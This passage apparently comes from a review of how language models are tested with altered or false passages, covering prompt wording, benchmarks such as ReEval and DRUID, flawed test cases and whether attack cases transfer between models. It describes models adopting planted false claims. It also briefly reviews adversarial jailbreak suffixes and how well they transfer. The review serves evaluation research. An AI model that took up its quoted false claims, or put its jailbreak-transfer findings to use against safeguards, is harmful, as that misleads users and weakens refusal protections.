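The increase in adoption was larger on questions that a model could answer without a passage. For o4-mini, it was 60.4 points on those questions and 41.1 on the rest, so the prompt was overriding what the model already knew. With true passages, almost all of the lost answers became abstentions (97.5% for GPT-5.1). Both failures sometimes occurred on the same question. Asked which caucus Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but accepted a false passage that named the "Freedom First Caucus".

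The wording of the checking prompt probably explains part of this. It lets models use their own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions, but they must then either answer, if the passage provides good evidence, or abstain. The prompt doesn't tell a model that rejects the passage to give its own answer, so following the instructions loses some correct answers. This doesn't explain why the models adopted so many false answers when they could have abstained. But the check was weak, because the models had no second document to compare and a false passage can be relevant and consistent.

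### Separating the check from the priority

The checking prompt changes two things at once, since it adds a check and gives the passage priority. To separate them, Lai and Huang tested two more prompts on 902 questions about events after the cutoffs. One gives the passage priority without asking for a check. The other asks the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer:

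| Model | Main prompt | Passage priority, no check | Passage priority and check | Weighing, knowledge preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% |

The difference between the first two columns estimates the effect of priority, and the difference between the second and third estimates the effect of the check. In all five models, priority raised adoption and the check lowered it. For o4-mini, priority added 15.1 points and the check removed only 1.8, so the combined prompt increased adoption by 13.3 points. For Llama 4 Maverick, priority added 6.0 points and the check removed 17.5, a net decrease of 11.5 points.

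The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two instructions, because the prompts also differ in what the model should do when the passage is insufficient. The priority prompt lets the model fall back on its own knowledge, while the checking prompt tells it to abstain. Part of the apparent effect of checking may therefore come from a stronger push to abstain. Lai and Huang also tested the instructions separately only on newer events, so passage priority is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the large increases on older events.

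The results differ for the newer events because the models had few correct answers to lose. They also already adopted most of the false answers under the main prompt, so adoption could not rise much. On the full set of newer questions, the checking prompt raised adoption only for o4-mini, from 80.5% to 94.2%. It lowered adoption for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 71.6% to 60.9%, but of the 247 false answers that Claude stopped giving, 243 became abstentions and only 4 became correct answers. Claude's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

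### What a warning recovered

Lai and Huang then tried a prompt warning that the passage may be "deliberately misleading" and telling the model to put its own knowledge first. They applied it to the older questions on which the checking prompt had changed a correct answer to the false one. The warning prompt restored the correct answer in 546 of 552 cases for GPT-5.1 (98.9%) and 611 of 707 for o4-mini (86.4%). For the other three models, it restored the correct answer in 82.5% to 94.7% of cases.

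These recovery rates may overstate the warning's effect. The models had answered all of these questions correctly under the main prompt, which also favours their own knowledge, so removing the instruction to prioritise the passage might have restored many of the answers without any warning. Comparing the warning prompt with the main prompt gives better evidence of the warning's effect. On questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without a passage, adoption fell from 33.1% under the main prompt to 12.9% under the warning prompt. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in each model.

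That small drop in accuracy was measured on older events, where a true passage often agrees with the model's memory. It may not hold when the memory is out of date and the passage corrects it. On the 902 newer questions, where only o4-mini was tested, the warning lowered adoption from 82.3% to 75.2% and accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. Another prompt told o4-mini to settle on its own answer before reading the passage. Adoption was 84.1%, no better than with the main prompt, perhaps because the model seldom had an answer of its own.

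The results have several limitations. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the replies. Lai and Huang describe all but one of their comparisons as exploratory. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the current frontier, so the effects may differ in size in newer models.

### Asking for Bob's opinion

Prompts can also push a model to rely on the passage without giving it an explicit rule. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the passage as something a man named Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". A model can answer a factual question from memory, but it has to read the passage to learn what Bob thinks.

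They tested the idea on a GPT-3.5 model with Natural Questions passages in which a program had replaced the answer with another name. They used only questions that the model could answer closed-book. The table gives the memorisation ratio, which is lower when the model follows the passage more often:

| Prompt | No worked examples | Examples with true facts | Examples with altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
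| Plain | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to read the text | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The opinion prompt helped in every column, but the choice of examples mattered more. Examples with true facts made the model rely more on memory, probably because it could have answered them without reading the passage. Examples with altered facts showed it that it should follow the passage over its memory. The gain on altered passages came with little loss on unaltered ones. Without examples, the share of replies containing the right answer on unaltered passages was 92.1% with the plain prompt and 90.5% with the combined one.

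The combined prompt also made the model better at abstaining. When search results didn't contain the answer to a news question, the model correctly chose "I don't know" 87.8% of the time with the combined prompt and 30.6% with the plain prompt, though the test had only about 50 such questions. Zhou and colleagues assume throughout that the passage is reliable. If the passage is wrong, a prompt that makes the model report it faithfully gives no protection against the error.

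Yu and colleagues tried the combined prompt on ReEval's cases and found no consistent benefit. These are the entailment scores on Natural Questions, without worked examples:

| Model | Swapped, plain | Swapped, opinion | Enriched, plain | Enriched, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 56.7% | 58.8% | 42.8% | 42.7% |
| ChatGPT | 77.3% | 43.0% | 61.8% | 50.4% |
| Claude 2 | 59.1% | 71.8% | 43.5% | 52.6% |
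| PaLM | 74.7% | 79.2% | 66.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.3% | 82.5% | 68.4% | 58.3% |

ChatGPT's sharp drop in score on swapped passages may be a recording error. Its reported exact-match score is 44.7%, higher than its entailment score of 43.0% for the same replies, although a reply identical to the reference answer should nearly always pass the entailment check. Apart from this result, the prompt helped every model on swapped passages, though two of them only slightly. On enriched passages, it lowered the scores of ChatGPT, PaLM and GPT-4 by 8 to 11 points.

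The difference makes some sense because the prompt was designed to stop models from answering from memory. Enriched passages keep the true answer, so ignoring memory doesn't improve a model's answers there. Many of the swapped cases also don't contradict the model's memory, so there are fewer errors for the prompt to correct than in the original study.

The wording also changed in ways unrelated to Bob. PaLM's plain prompt asks for a complete, friendly answer and lets the model ignore an irrelevant passage. The opinion version drops both instructions, which may explain PaLM's gain on swapped passages. Variants of the opinion prompt remain in use. *Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for testing whether models stay within a supplied set of facts, includes one that presents the facts as a person's stated beliefs.

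### What a test report should state about its prompt

A report should print the full prompt for each model, including any system message, worked examples and earlier turns. Yu and colleagues do this, so readers can see that PaLM's prompt allowed it to ignore a passage and GPT-4's did not. A phrase such as "we asked the model to verify the context" is too vague because it leaves out which source has priority.

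The report should also state which replies the prompt allows. A model that may only repeat the passage or abstain can't correct a false claim, and one that must give only an answer can't point out a conflict. If the conversation contains an earlier answer, readers need to know whether the model or the tester wrote it, and whether it appears in the model's turn or the user's.

For a deployed system, the relevant prompt is the one used in deployment. Supporting a general claim about a model requires testing it with at least two prompts, one that favours the passage and one that favours the model's knowledge, with true and false passages under each. The results belong in separate columns because an average would hide differences between prompts. For example, o4-mini adopted false answers 34% of the time under one prompt and 87% under another.

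## Checking that the altered cases are fair

Automatic tests produce thousands of altered passages that nobody reads, and some of them don't support the answer the tester expects. Failures on these passages raise a model's failure rate, but they result from flaws in the test rather than from how the model uses evidence. Even a sound case can mislead if it looks nothing like the documents people give to models.

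### How a case goes wrong

An altered passage may still contain the old answer, or clues to it that can be harder to spot than a name. For example, ReEval's altered passage about castles in England still described William the Conqueror's castles. When Longpre and colleagues replaced Saint Peter with the fashion designer Mary Quant in a passage about the gates of heaven, it still described the guard as "the keeper of the 'keys to the kingdom'", which fits Saint Peter. A model that answers "Saint Peter" may have ignored the passage, or it may have inferred the answer from that description.

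The new answer may also not fit the rest of the passage, as when the United States declares war on Taiwan in a passage about World War I. Jeripity Venkata attributes models' tendency to keep their original answers in early tests to such mismatches, but did not run an experiment that varied them.

Sometimes the altered passage supports no answer because the rewriting model dropped or garbled the key sentence. Context enriching seems especially prone to this, since the generator model has to merge several texts. The test would then count abstaining as an error, even though it is the right response.

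Finally, the planted claim may be so absurd that it is reasonable for a model to reject it. One of Jeripity Venkata's randomly chosen false answers named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who had died decades earlier.

Jeripity Venkata found the absurd cases by reading the 60 in which Llama 4 Maverick had kept its own answer after being given the false sentence alone. Only a minority of the 60 were absurd, and in most of the others Llama had learned the fact in training. Removing all 60 weakened the link between a subject's popularity and the model's resistance in the two-turn test, though the link remained statistically significant. This probably overcorrects, since many of the removed cases were sound and were dropped only because the model kept its answer. A tester can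 avoid the problem by screening out impossible dates before running any model.

### String tests, checking models and human readers

The easiest check is to search the passage for particular words. In FutureBench, Lai and Huang require the true passage to contain the correct answer, the false passage to contain the planted answer but not the correct one, and the incomplete passage to contain neither. A program regenerates any passage that fails. They point out that a passage can contain an answer's words without supporting that answer. They also released a sample of 100 items for closer review, with criteria such as whether the false claim is plausible, but they collected no human judgements.

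An entailment model can test meaning as well as wording, and Xie and colleagues used one on their invented passages. It can also confirm that a conflict exists. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used one for this in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They wanted questions on which a model's closed-book answer was wrong and a real passage gave the right one. For example, asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, a model might answer "malaria", while the passage gives the correct answer, cholera. They used one program to remove closed-book answers that were correct but worded differently from the reference, and an entailment model to remove those that the passage supported.

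With these filters, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.4% of the Natural Questions cases and 1.3% of the HotpotQA cases. When Kortukov and colleagues dropped the filters and graded by exact match, the figures rose to 7.3% and 8.0%. Much of the apparent failure to update came from answers that were already correct, such as "three" where the reference had "3".

A general language model can review whole cases, as in FaithEval, where three people then checked its work. But the model also has its own knowledge, so it may reject a sound passage because the planted claim is false, much as judge models misgrade answers when the reference answer is false. If the same model wrote the passages, it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

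Human readers are slower, so testers usually show them a sample. Yu and colleagues drew 500 swapped passages, 500 enriched by question and 500 enriched by evidence. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each passage and decided whether it could lead them to the correct answer. To catch people who clicked at random, Yu and colleagues made a tenth of the items validation questions whose answers they already knew, and accepted work only from people who got at least 90% of these right. By majority vote, 90.8% of the swapped passages could lead readers to the correct answer, as could 92.4% of those enriched by question and 88.8% of those enriched by evidence.

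With 500 passages in each group, these figures are accurate to within about three percentage points, but they don't cover every fault. A worker who checks only whether a passage supports the planted answer would approve one that also contains the old answer.

Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples of each type themselves. To check correctness, a grader read the question and the altered passage and highlighted the answer, which they then compared with the substituted answer. To check fluency, a grader judged whether the substituted answer was grammatical in its place.

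| Passage | Fluent | Reader found the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 91% |
| Answer replaced by another name for the same thing | 86% | 80% |
| Answer replaced by one of the same type from the question set | 84% | 82% |
| Answer replaced by a Wikidata entry chosen for its popularity | 98% | 87% |
| Answer replaced by one of a different type | 16% | not measured |

The first row matters most, because readers missed the expected answer in 9% of unaltered passages, so about half of the 18% miss rate for answers of the same type was present before the swap. The samples are small enough that the true rates could be six to eight points higher or lower, so the popularity swaps may have done no harm. For ReEval, Yu and colleagues did not have people rate the original passages, so some of their 9.2% of unsupportive swapped cases may also come from poor originals instead of poor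 rewriting.

### What faulty cases do to a failure rate

After the swap, GPT-4 failed 15.3% of the Natural Questions cases that it had answered correctly before. Some of those failures may have come from the 9.2% of passages that readers found unsupportive. Yu and colleagues don't estimate how many, but a simple calculation sets limits. Let *F* be the reported failure rate, *f* the share of faulty cases and *g* the failure rate on them. The failure rate on sound cases, *s*, is then

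$$s = \frac{F - fg}{1 - f}$$

If GPT-4 failed every faulty case, *g* is 1 and its failure rate on sound cases is (15.3 − 9.2)/90.8, or about 6.7%. If it failed none of them, the rate is 16.8%. These bounds are calculated here from the published figures and are not results of the ReEval study. They assume that the readers judged the passages correctly, that the automatic grader scored GPT-4's replies correctly, and that faults were as common among the cases GPT-4 had answered correctly before the swap as in the readers' sample. Sampling error alone could put the lower bound anywhere from about 4% to 9%.

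The true rate probably lies between the two bounds. Even if readers found that a passage did not support the planted answer, the passage may still contain that answer in a muddled sentence, and GPT-4 could pass by copying it. If GPT-4 failed half of the faulty cases, the rate on the sound ones would be 11.8%.

Faulty cases distort the scores of good models more than those of bad ones. Alpaca-7B's reported failure rate was 28.3%, about 1.9 times GPT-4's. If both models failed every faulty case, Alpaca's failure rate on sound cases would be 21.1%, about 3.1 times GPT-4's. Faulty cases can therefore hide much of the difference between models. A later model that never failed a sound case could still have a reported failure rate of 9%.

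Faults affect enriched questions more because a model has to answer both versions correctly. If faults in the two versions are unrelated, both are sound for only about 82% of questions (0.924 × 0.888). GPT-4 failed about 26% of enriched Natural Questions cases, but by the same reasoning its failure rate could be as low as 10% on questions with two sound versions.

Testers can replace these bounds with a better estimate by having people read the cases that the model failed. Kortukov and colleagues did this for 100 wrong answers that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, gave to Natural Questions items after reading real passages:

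| What the readers found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Answer in the wrong format | 42 |
| Answer correct, but the reference answer was wrong | 13 |
| Answer correct, but different from the reference answer | 10 |
| Passage illegible or insufficient | 3 |
| Model took the wrong part of the passage | 13 |
| Model misread a table | 12 |
| Model wrongly claimed that the answer was missing | 5 |
| Model gave an answer that was not in the passage | 4 |

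The counts add up to 102, so there is a small error somewhere, but only about a third of the answers were clear failures to use the passage, and nobody had altered these passages. Reading only the failures can lower the failure rate but never raise it. Some passes are undeserved, so testers should read a sample of passes too.

### Do made-up conflicts exaggerate failure?

A well-constructed test case can still be unrealistic. Kortukov and colleagues argue that earlier tests made models seem more likely to keep their memorised answers than they are, because those tests used false passages to contradict correct answers the models had memorised. In ordinary use, people want a document to correct a model's wrong answers. With real passages from six question sets, three open models kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. In an earlier test by Longpre and colleagues, one T5 model they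 had trained kept its memorised answers in up to 20% of cases, and another in up to 75%.

The gap is too large for realism alone to explain. Kortukov and colleagues tested newer chat models and used different questions. A model that wrongly answers "malaria" may only be guessing, and models change their answers more easily when they have low confidence in them. Chat models also gave up most of their memorised answers when Xie and colleagues showed them invented passages, so the rate can be low even without a realistic document.

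Real documents also revealed a weakness that carefully cleaned tests would miss. Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B were 2 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when it appeared in the passage. In one example, a model answered from memory that Beyoncé headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, and it kept that answer after reading a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. The mention itself seems to be part of the cause. When Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer after the passage under the label "Unrelated text", Llama2-7B kept that answer in 12.5% of Natural Questions cases instead of 1.4%.

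A string test that rejects every passage containing the old answer removes ambiguous cases but also realistic ones, since a corrected document often mentions what it corrects. A better rule would allow the old answer to appear as long as the passage makes clear that it is not the answer to the question.

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared real and synthetic evidence. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sources and paired them with 5,490 pieces of evidence, most of which they found through web searches. People judged whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The dataset, DRUID, is much messier than the synthetic sets. Half of its evidence was insufficient to settle the claim, and about a third of the claims had both supporting and refuting evidence. The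 average piece was 745 characters long, compared with 45 in CounterFact, where the evidence for the claim "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC" is the same sentence.

Conflicts with memory were also less common in DRUID. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book verdict conflicted with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The DRUID figure is too high for such conflicts to be "rare in retrieved data", as Hagström and colleagues call them, even though only a sixth of DRUID's evidence is supporting. Fact-checkers choose disputed claims, so ordinary questions may produce fewer conflicts than DRUID.

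To measure how well the models used the evidence, they looked at the probabilities of three verdicts on each claim: true, false and none. For each verdict *t*, they scaled the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{1 - P(t \mid C)} & \text{if the probability rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{P(t \mid C)} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

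Here *C* is the claim and *E* is the evidence. A change counts as positive if it is in the direction the evidence justifies and negative otherwise. The formula averages the three results, but the reported scores are sums, which can range from −3 to 3. A negative score means that the evidence moved the model in the wrong direction.

| Model | Evidence | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
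| Llama 3.1 8B | Refutes the claim | 0.40 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supports the claim | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Refutes the claim | −0.30 | −0.66 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Supports the claim | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.74 |

The synthetic sets exaggerate the models' failure to use refuting evidence. Both models used this evidence better in DRUID, and the clearly negative scores appear only in the synthetic sets. With supporting evidence, the synthetic sets mostly understate failure. Both models score much higher on ConflictQA than on DRUID, and Llama also scores much higher on CounterFact than on DRUID. Averaging over both kinds of evidence would hide these opposite errors.

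The comparison may also favour the real documents. Hagström and colleagues chose their prompts, each with three worked examples, by trying them on a sample from DRUID. When they used a prompt without examples, Llama's average score on DRUID fell from 0.84 to 0.34, below its averages on CounterFact (0.57) and ConflictQA (0.56). Both models are small and now old. The study is good evidence that results from synthetic sets may not carry over to real documents, but testers cannot correct those results by a fixed amount.

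### What a stress test is for

Rare and difficult cases are legitimate in a stress test, because a problem can be important even if it is rare. A hospital, for example, would want to know about a failure that affects one patient record in a thousand. Kortukov and colleagues give the same reason for closely studying the cases where models kept a wrong answer after reading a real document, which seldom happened. They compare this with research on adversarial attacks, which are also rare in practice.

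This argument justifies unusual cases but not nonsensical ones. A passage that mentions a fact's old value next to its new one is a fair test, but a passage that gives an Assyrian king a son in the US Senate is not. The argument also means that the failure rate alone doesn't predict how often a model will make errors in everyday use. If 5% of a company's documents contradicted what a model remembers, and the model failed on 15% of those, the conflicts would cause errors on 0.75% of all documents. A swapped test measures only the 15%, so the tester has to measure the 5% separately.

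### Selecting the cases that a model fails

Some testers make a test set harder by keeping only the cases that a particular model gets wrong, since cases that every model passes don't help distinguish between models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that this removes whatever the chosen model already does well, so the set no longer covers the whole task. The filtering also puts that model at a disadvantage, because an equally good model may make different mistakes.

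In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the practice of using a model to select test examples. The selected sets were harder, but the ranking of models could change depending on which model was used for the selection. The sets also contained an unusually large share of examples on which human annotators disagreed.

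Keeping only the cases a model fails can raise the share of faulty ones. In ReEval, 9.2% of the altered cases were faulty, and GPT-4 failed 15.3% of them overall. In the extreme case where GPT-4 failed every faulty case, 60% of its failures would be faulty cases. Yu and colleagues avoid this by keeping altered cases whether or not a model fails them. Worst-case searches, such as those that reword questions, keep the failures by design, so the cases they keep need human review more than a random sample does.

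## Whether cases built on one model work on others

ChatGPT built all the cases behind ReEval's main results, and five models, including ChatGPT, answered them. Yu and colleagues call the test a self-attack when a model answers cases it built and a cross-attack when it answers another model's cases. They conclude that their cases transfer to every model they tried, so a tester can build cases with a cheap model and use them on an expensive one. Their data support this conclusion much better for some meanings of "transfer" than for others.

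### What "transfer" can mean

The weakest kind of transfer, which can be called error transfer, means that other models also make errors on the cases. ReEval's data support error transfer, since GPT-4 failed on 15.3% of swapped cases and faulty passages probably explain only some of those failures.

Item transfer is a stronger claim. It means that the cases one model fails are also the ones another model tends to fail, so a tester could find GPT-4's weak spots by finding ChatGPT's. Total scores can't establish this. Suppose that model A fails a share *a* of the cases and model B fails a share *b*. The share *j* that both models fail can then lie anywhere in this range:

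$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\leq\; j \;\leq\; \min(a, b)$$

In a sample of 500 swapped cases that ChatGPT built, ChatGPT failed 33.8% and GPT-4 failed 16.0%. Based on these rates alone, the share of cases that both models failed could be anywhere from 0%, if they had no failures in common, to 16.0%, if ChatGPT failed every case that GPT-4 failed. If their failures were unrelated, the share would be about 5.4%, the product of the two rates.

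Item transfer requires model B to fail more often on the cases that model A failed than on the cases that A passed. A tester who has the individual replies can check this. If *a* is the share of cases that A failed, *b* the share that B failed, and *j* the share that both failed, then B's failure rate is *j*/*a* on the cases that A failed and (*b* − *j*)/(1 − *a*) on the cases that A passed. Yu and colleagues publish only totals, so their study doesn't show whether item transfer occurred.

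Faulty cases can also produce overlap that looks like item transfer. Most models will fail on a passage that doesn't support the expected answer, so their failures will overlap even if they share no weakness. Readers found that 9.2% of ReEval's swapped passages didn't support the expected answer. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 both failed on all of these, that alone would put the overlap well above 5.4%. Testers should therefore remove faulty cases before measuring overlap.

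Rank transfer means that the target models rank in the same order on cases from one generator model as they would on new cases from another. It matters most to someone choosing between models. Showing that a set of cases causes errors in every model is not enough to establish it, because the cases can still be unfairly hard for one of them.

### ReEval's comparison of generators

To see how much the generator matters, Yu and colleagues built more cases with GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B. They used Alpaca only for answer swapping, since context enriching is a harder writing task. Budget limits kept each set to 500 Natural Questions examples. The table gives entailment scores for prompts with five worked examples:

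| Target model | Swapped by ChatGPT | Swapped by GPT-4 | Swapped by Alpaca-7B | Enriched by ChatGPT | Enriched by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 61.2% | 68.2% | 65.8% | 52.2% | 42.4% |
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 71.6% | 61.4% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| PaLM | 81.4% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 76.4% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 37.6% |

On swapped cases, PaLM and GPT-4 score higher than ChatGPT and Alpaca whichever model built the cases. This is some evidence that models keep their ranking across sets of cases when the differences between them are large. When the differences are smaller, the ranking can change. GPT-4 is 2.6 points ahead of PaLM on the cases ChatGPT built but 9.6 points behind on the cases GPT-4 built, and Alpaca overtakes ChatGPT on the cases Alpaca built. With only 500 cases, gaps of three or four points could also be due to chance.

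On the enriched cases, however, the models' ranking depends on which model built the cases. GPT-4 scores highest of the four models on ChatGPT's cases and lowest on the cases it built itself. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is better at combining several passages, which makes its enriched text more complex. That would explain why the other three models also did worse on GPT-4's cases, but they lost only 3 to 10 points, while GPT-4 lost 37.

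GPT-4's last place also depends on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues presented the passage as Bob's opinion, GPT-4 scored 52.4% on its own enriched cases, second only to PaLM. The same change lowered its score on ChatGPT's enriched cases from 74.2% to 71.0%. The paper includes no sample of GPT-4's replies to its own cases, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 misread the passages, declined to answer or worded its answers in a way that the entailment model rejected.

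A more capable model doesn't always generate harder test cases. For answer swapping, the other three models scored 5 to 7 points higher on cases generated by GPT-4 than on those generated by ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 chose planted answers that models accept more readily.

The scores in the table mostly contradict Yu and colleagues' claim that all three generator models were most vulnerable to their own cases. On swapped cases, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both did worst on Alpaca's cases, while Alpaca did worst on ChatGPT's. On enriched cases, ChatGPT did worse on GPT-4's cases than on its own. Only GPT-4's result on enriched cases fits the claim.

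### When a weak generator looks strong

ChatGPT, PaLM and GPT-4 all had their lowest swapped scores on cases generated by Alpaca, the smallest of the three generators. When Yu and colleagues looked at the cases, they found that Alpaca sometimes proposed an invalid answer and sometimes failed to replace every occurrence of the old one. A target model that gives the old answer in such a case may have read the passage correctly, so the low scores alone don't show that Alpaca writes the best tests.

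The paper doesn't report how many of Alpaca's cases were faulty, but a rate of about 20% could explain why GPT-4 failed 26.2% of them and only 16.0% of ChatGPT's in this sample. This assumes that GPT-4 failed every faulty case. If 9.2% of ChatGPT's cases were faulty, as in the sample that people read, GPT-4 failed about 7.5% of the sound ones. If about 20% of Alpaca's were faulty, GPT-4's failure rate on the sound ones would also be about 7.5%. Alpaca's sound cases would then be no harder for GPT-4 than ChatGPT's.

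This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that a cheap model can be used to test an expensive one. ChatGPT was a weaker model than GPT-4, and people judged most of its passages to be sound, so its cases probably revealed real errors in GPT-4. But a low score on a cheap generator's cases isn't evidence that the generator works, because badly written cases also lower scores. Someone who picks the generator whose cases cause the most failures may be picking the one that writes the most flawed cases. A fairer comparison would have people check a sample of each generator's cases and would count only failures on sound ones.

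### The choice of questions or the writing?

In ReEval, the generator model both picks the questions and alters the passages, so self-attacks and cross-attacks differ in their questions as well as their alterations. Yu and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4 and Alpaca picked their own questions for this comparison or reused ChatGPT's. If the comparison followed ReEval's usual procedure, each model picked its own, and the procedure's two filters affect the scores in opposite directions.

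The open-book filter drops questions that the generator fails with the original passage, which makes a model's swapped cases look easier for that model than they are. Alpaca's results seem to show this effect. It scored 65.8% on its own swapped cases and 61.2% on ChatGPT's. On the full set of ChatGPT's swapped cases, its normalised accuracy, which leaves out the questions it had failed before the swap, was 67.5%. By that measure, its own cases were about as hard for it as ChatGPT's.

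The closed-book filter for enriched cases makes an attack look stronger against the model that generated the cases, because other models can sometimes answer from memory questions that the generator can't. GPT-4 could recall about 36% of the answers to ChatGPT's enriched questions, but memory would have helped it much less on questions it had picked itself.

Lost help from memory can explain some of GPT-4's drop from 74.2% to 37.6%, but not all of it. Suppose that GPT-4 correctly answered every question in ChatGPT's set that it could recall. It must then have answered at least this share of the others:

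$$\frac{74.2 - 36}{100 - 36} \approx 60\%$$

So without any help from memory, its score should still have been about 60%. If GPT-4's denser text lowered the score by another 10 points, the largest drop seen in any other model, it would be about 50%, which is 12 points above the actual result. The estimate is rough because the 36% comes from the full set of enriched questions, not the sample of 500.

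Some of the remaining gap may come from a mismatch between prompts. ReEval selects questions with a prompt that has no worked examples, but the comparison of generators used five. With the new prompt, GPT-4 may have failed some of its own questions even on the original passages. Adding examples lowered ChatGPT's entailment score on its own swapped cases from 77.3% to 65.3%. Running the original passages with the same five examples would have shown how much of each drop came from the prompt.

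Using a model to select test examples can put that model at a disadvantage, even when nobody alters the examples. Phang and colleagues used each of 18 older language models to filter the easy examples out of four existing test sets, then ranked all 18 on what remained. A model usually fell several places when it had done the filtering, and none rose. The only ones that didn't fall were already near the bottom. Phang and colleagues also examined test sets of examples that people had written to fool a particular model. On two of these, the targeted model, RoBERTa-Large, scored markedly below chance, while most of the others scored at about chance.

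ReEval's closed-book filter makes a similar selection, since it keeps questions that the generator gets wrong. To separate the effect of selection from that of the writing, testers could have every generator alter the same questions, using only those that every model in the study answers correctly with the original passage and incorrectly without it. Any extra difficulty in a self-attack would then have to come from the altered text. The drawback is that fewer questions would qualify with each added model.

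Other research suggests that a model's own writing can make a test easier for it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models create tests, mainly of machine translation, and grade the answers. The tests favoured the model that created them so much that each model ranked itself first. Part of the advantage came from the grading and part from the test text, which reflected the model's style. But *Silencer* (2025) found that some models' scores on model-written tests were biased downwards. In ReEval, a separate entailment model grades the answers, so only the advantage from style could apply. A self-attack may therefore be harder or easier than a cross-attack, depending on which effect is larger.

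### Shared errors between models

Cases built on one model are more likely to work on others if the models have similar weaknesses, and there is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second comparison, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

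Models agreed on their errors more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when their companies and designs differed. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

These results don't establish that cases built on one model work on others. The questions came without documents, and the results cover only those that both models got wrong. They show how often the wrong answers matched, not how often both models failed on the same question. Some of the matches may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause two correct answers to be counted as the same error.

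Still, the results suggest that swapped cases might transfer because models learn many of the same facts from the same web pages. If an altered passage contradicts one of those facts, the models that ignore the passage will all give the same old answer. Strong models share more of these facts than weak ones, so swapped cases should transfer best between strong models. Testers could check this prediction by grouping cases according to which models can answer them without the passage.

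Shared errors also limit what a tester gains by using several generators. Two generators from the same company may overlook the same faults, such as a leftover clue to the old answer. A third generator from another company would probably add more variety, but the results for accurate models suggest that the gain would still be limited.

### Changes of meaning and tuned strings

Research on jailbreaks suggests that an attack built on one model may not work on others. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless text that a program has tuned against a particular model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they did not consistently work on other models, although early results had led many researchers to believe they would work on almost any model. Strings tuned on one size of Llama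 2 did not reliably work on another size, and the models trained on preference comparisons to refuse unsafe requests were especially hard to attack.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that strings tuned on a Llama model with stronger safety training worked better on a Qwen model than strings tuned on the Qwen model worked on the Llama model. Transfer depended most on how far a string moved the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with refusing. Requests with similar meanings were only slightly more likely to be vulnerable to the same string.

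Changes to a passage's meaning may transfer between models better than tuned strings, because a tuned string exploits details of one model's parameters, which differ in other models. A swapped passage changes what the text states, so any model that can read it receives the new claim, and that claim conflicts with the old fact in any model that has learned it. Enriched passages are also longer and denser whichever model reads them.

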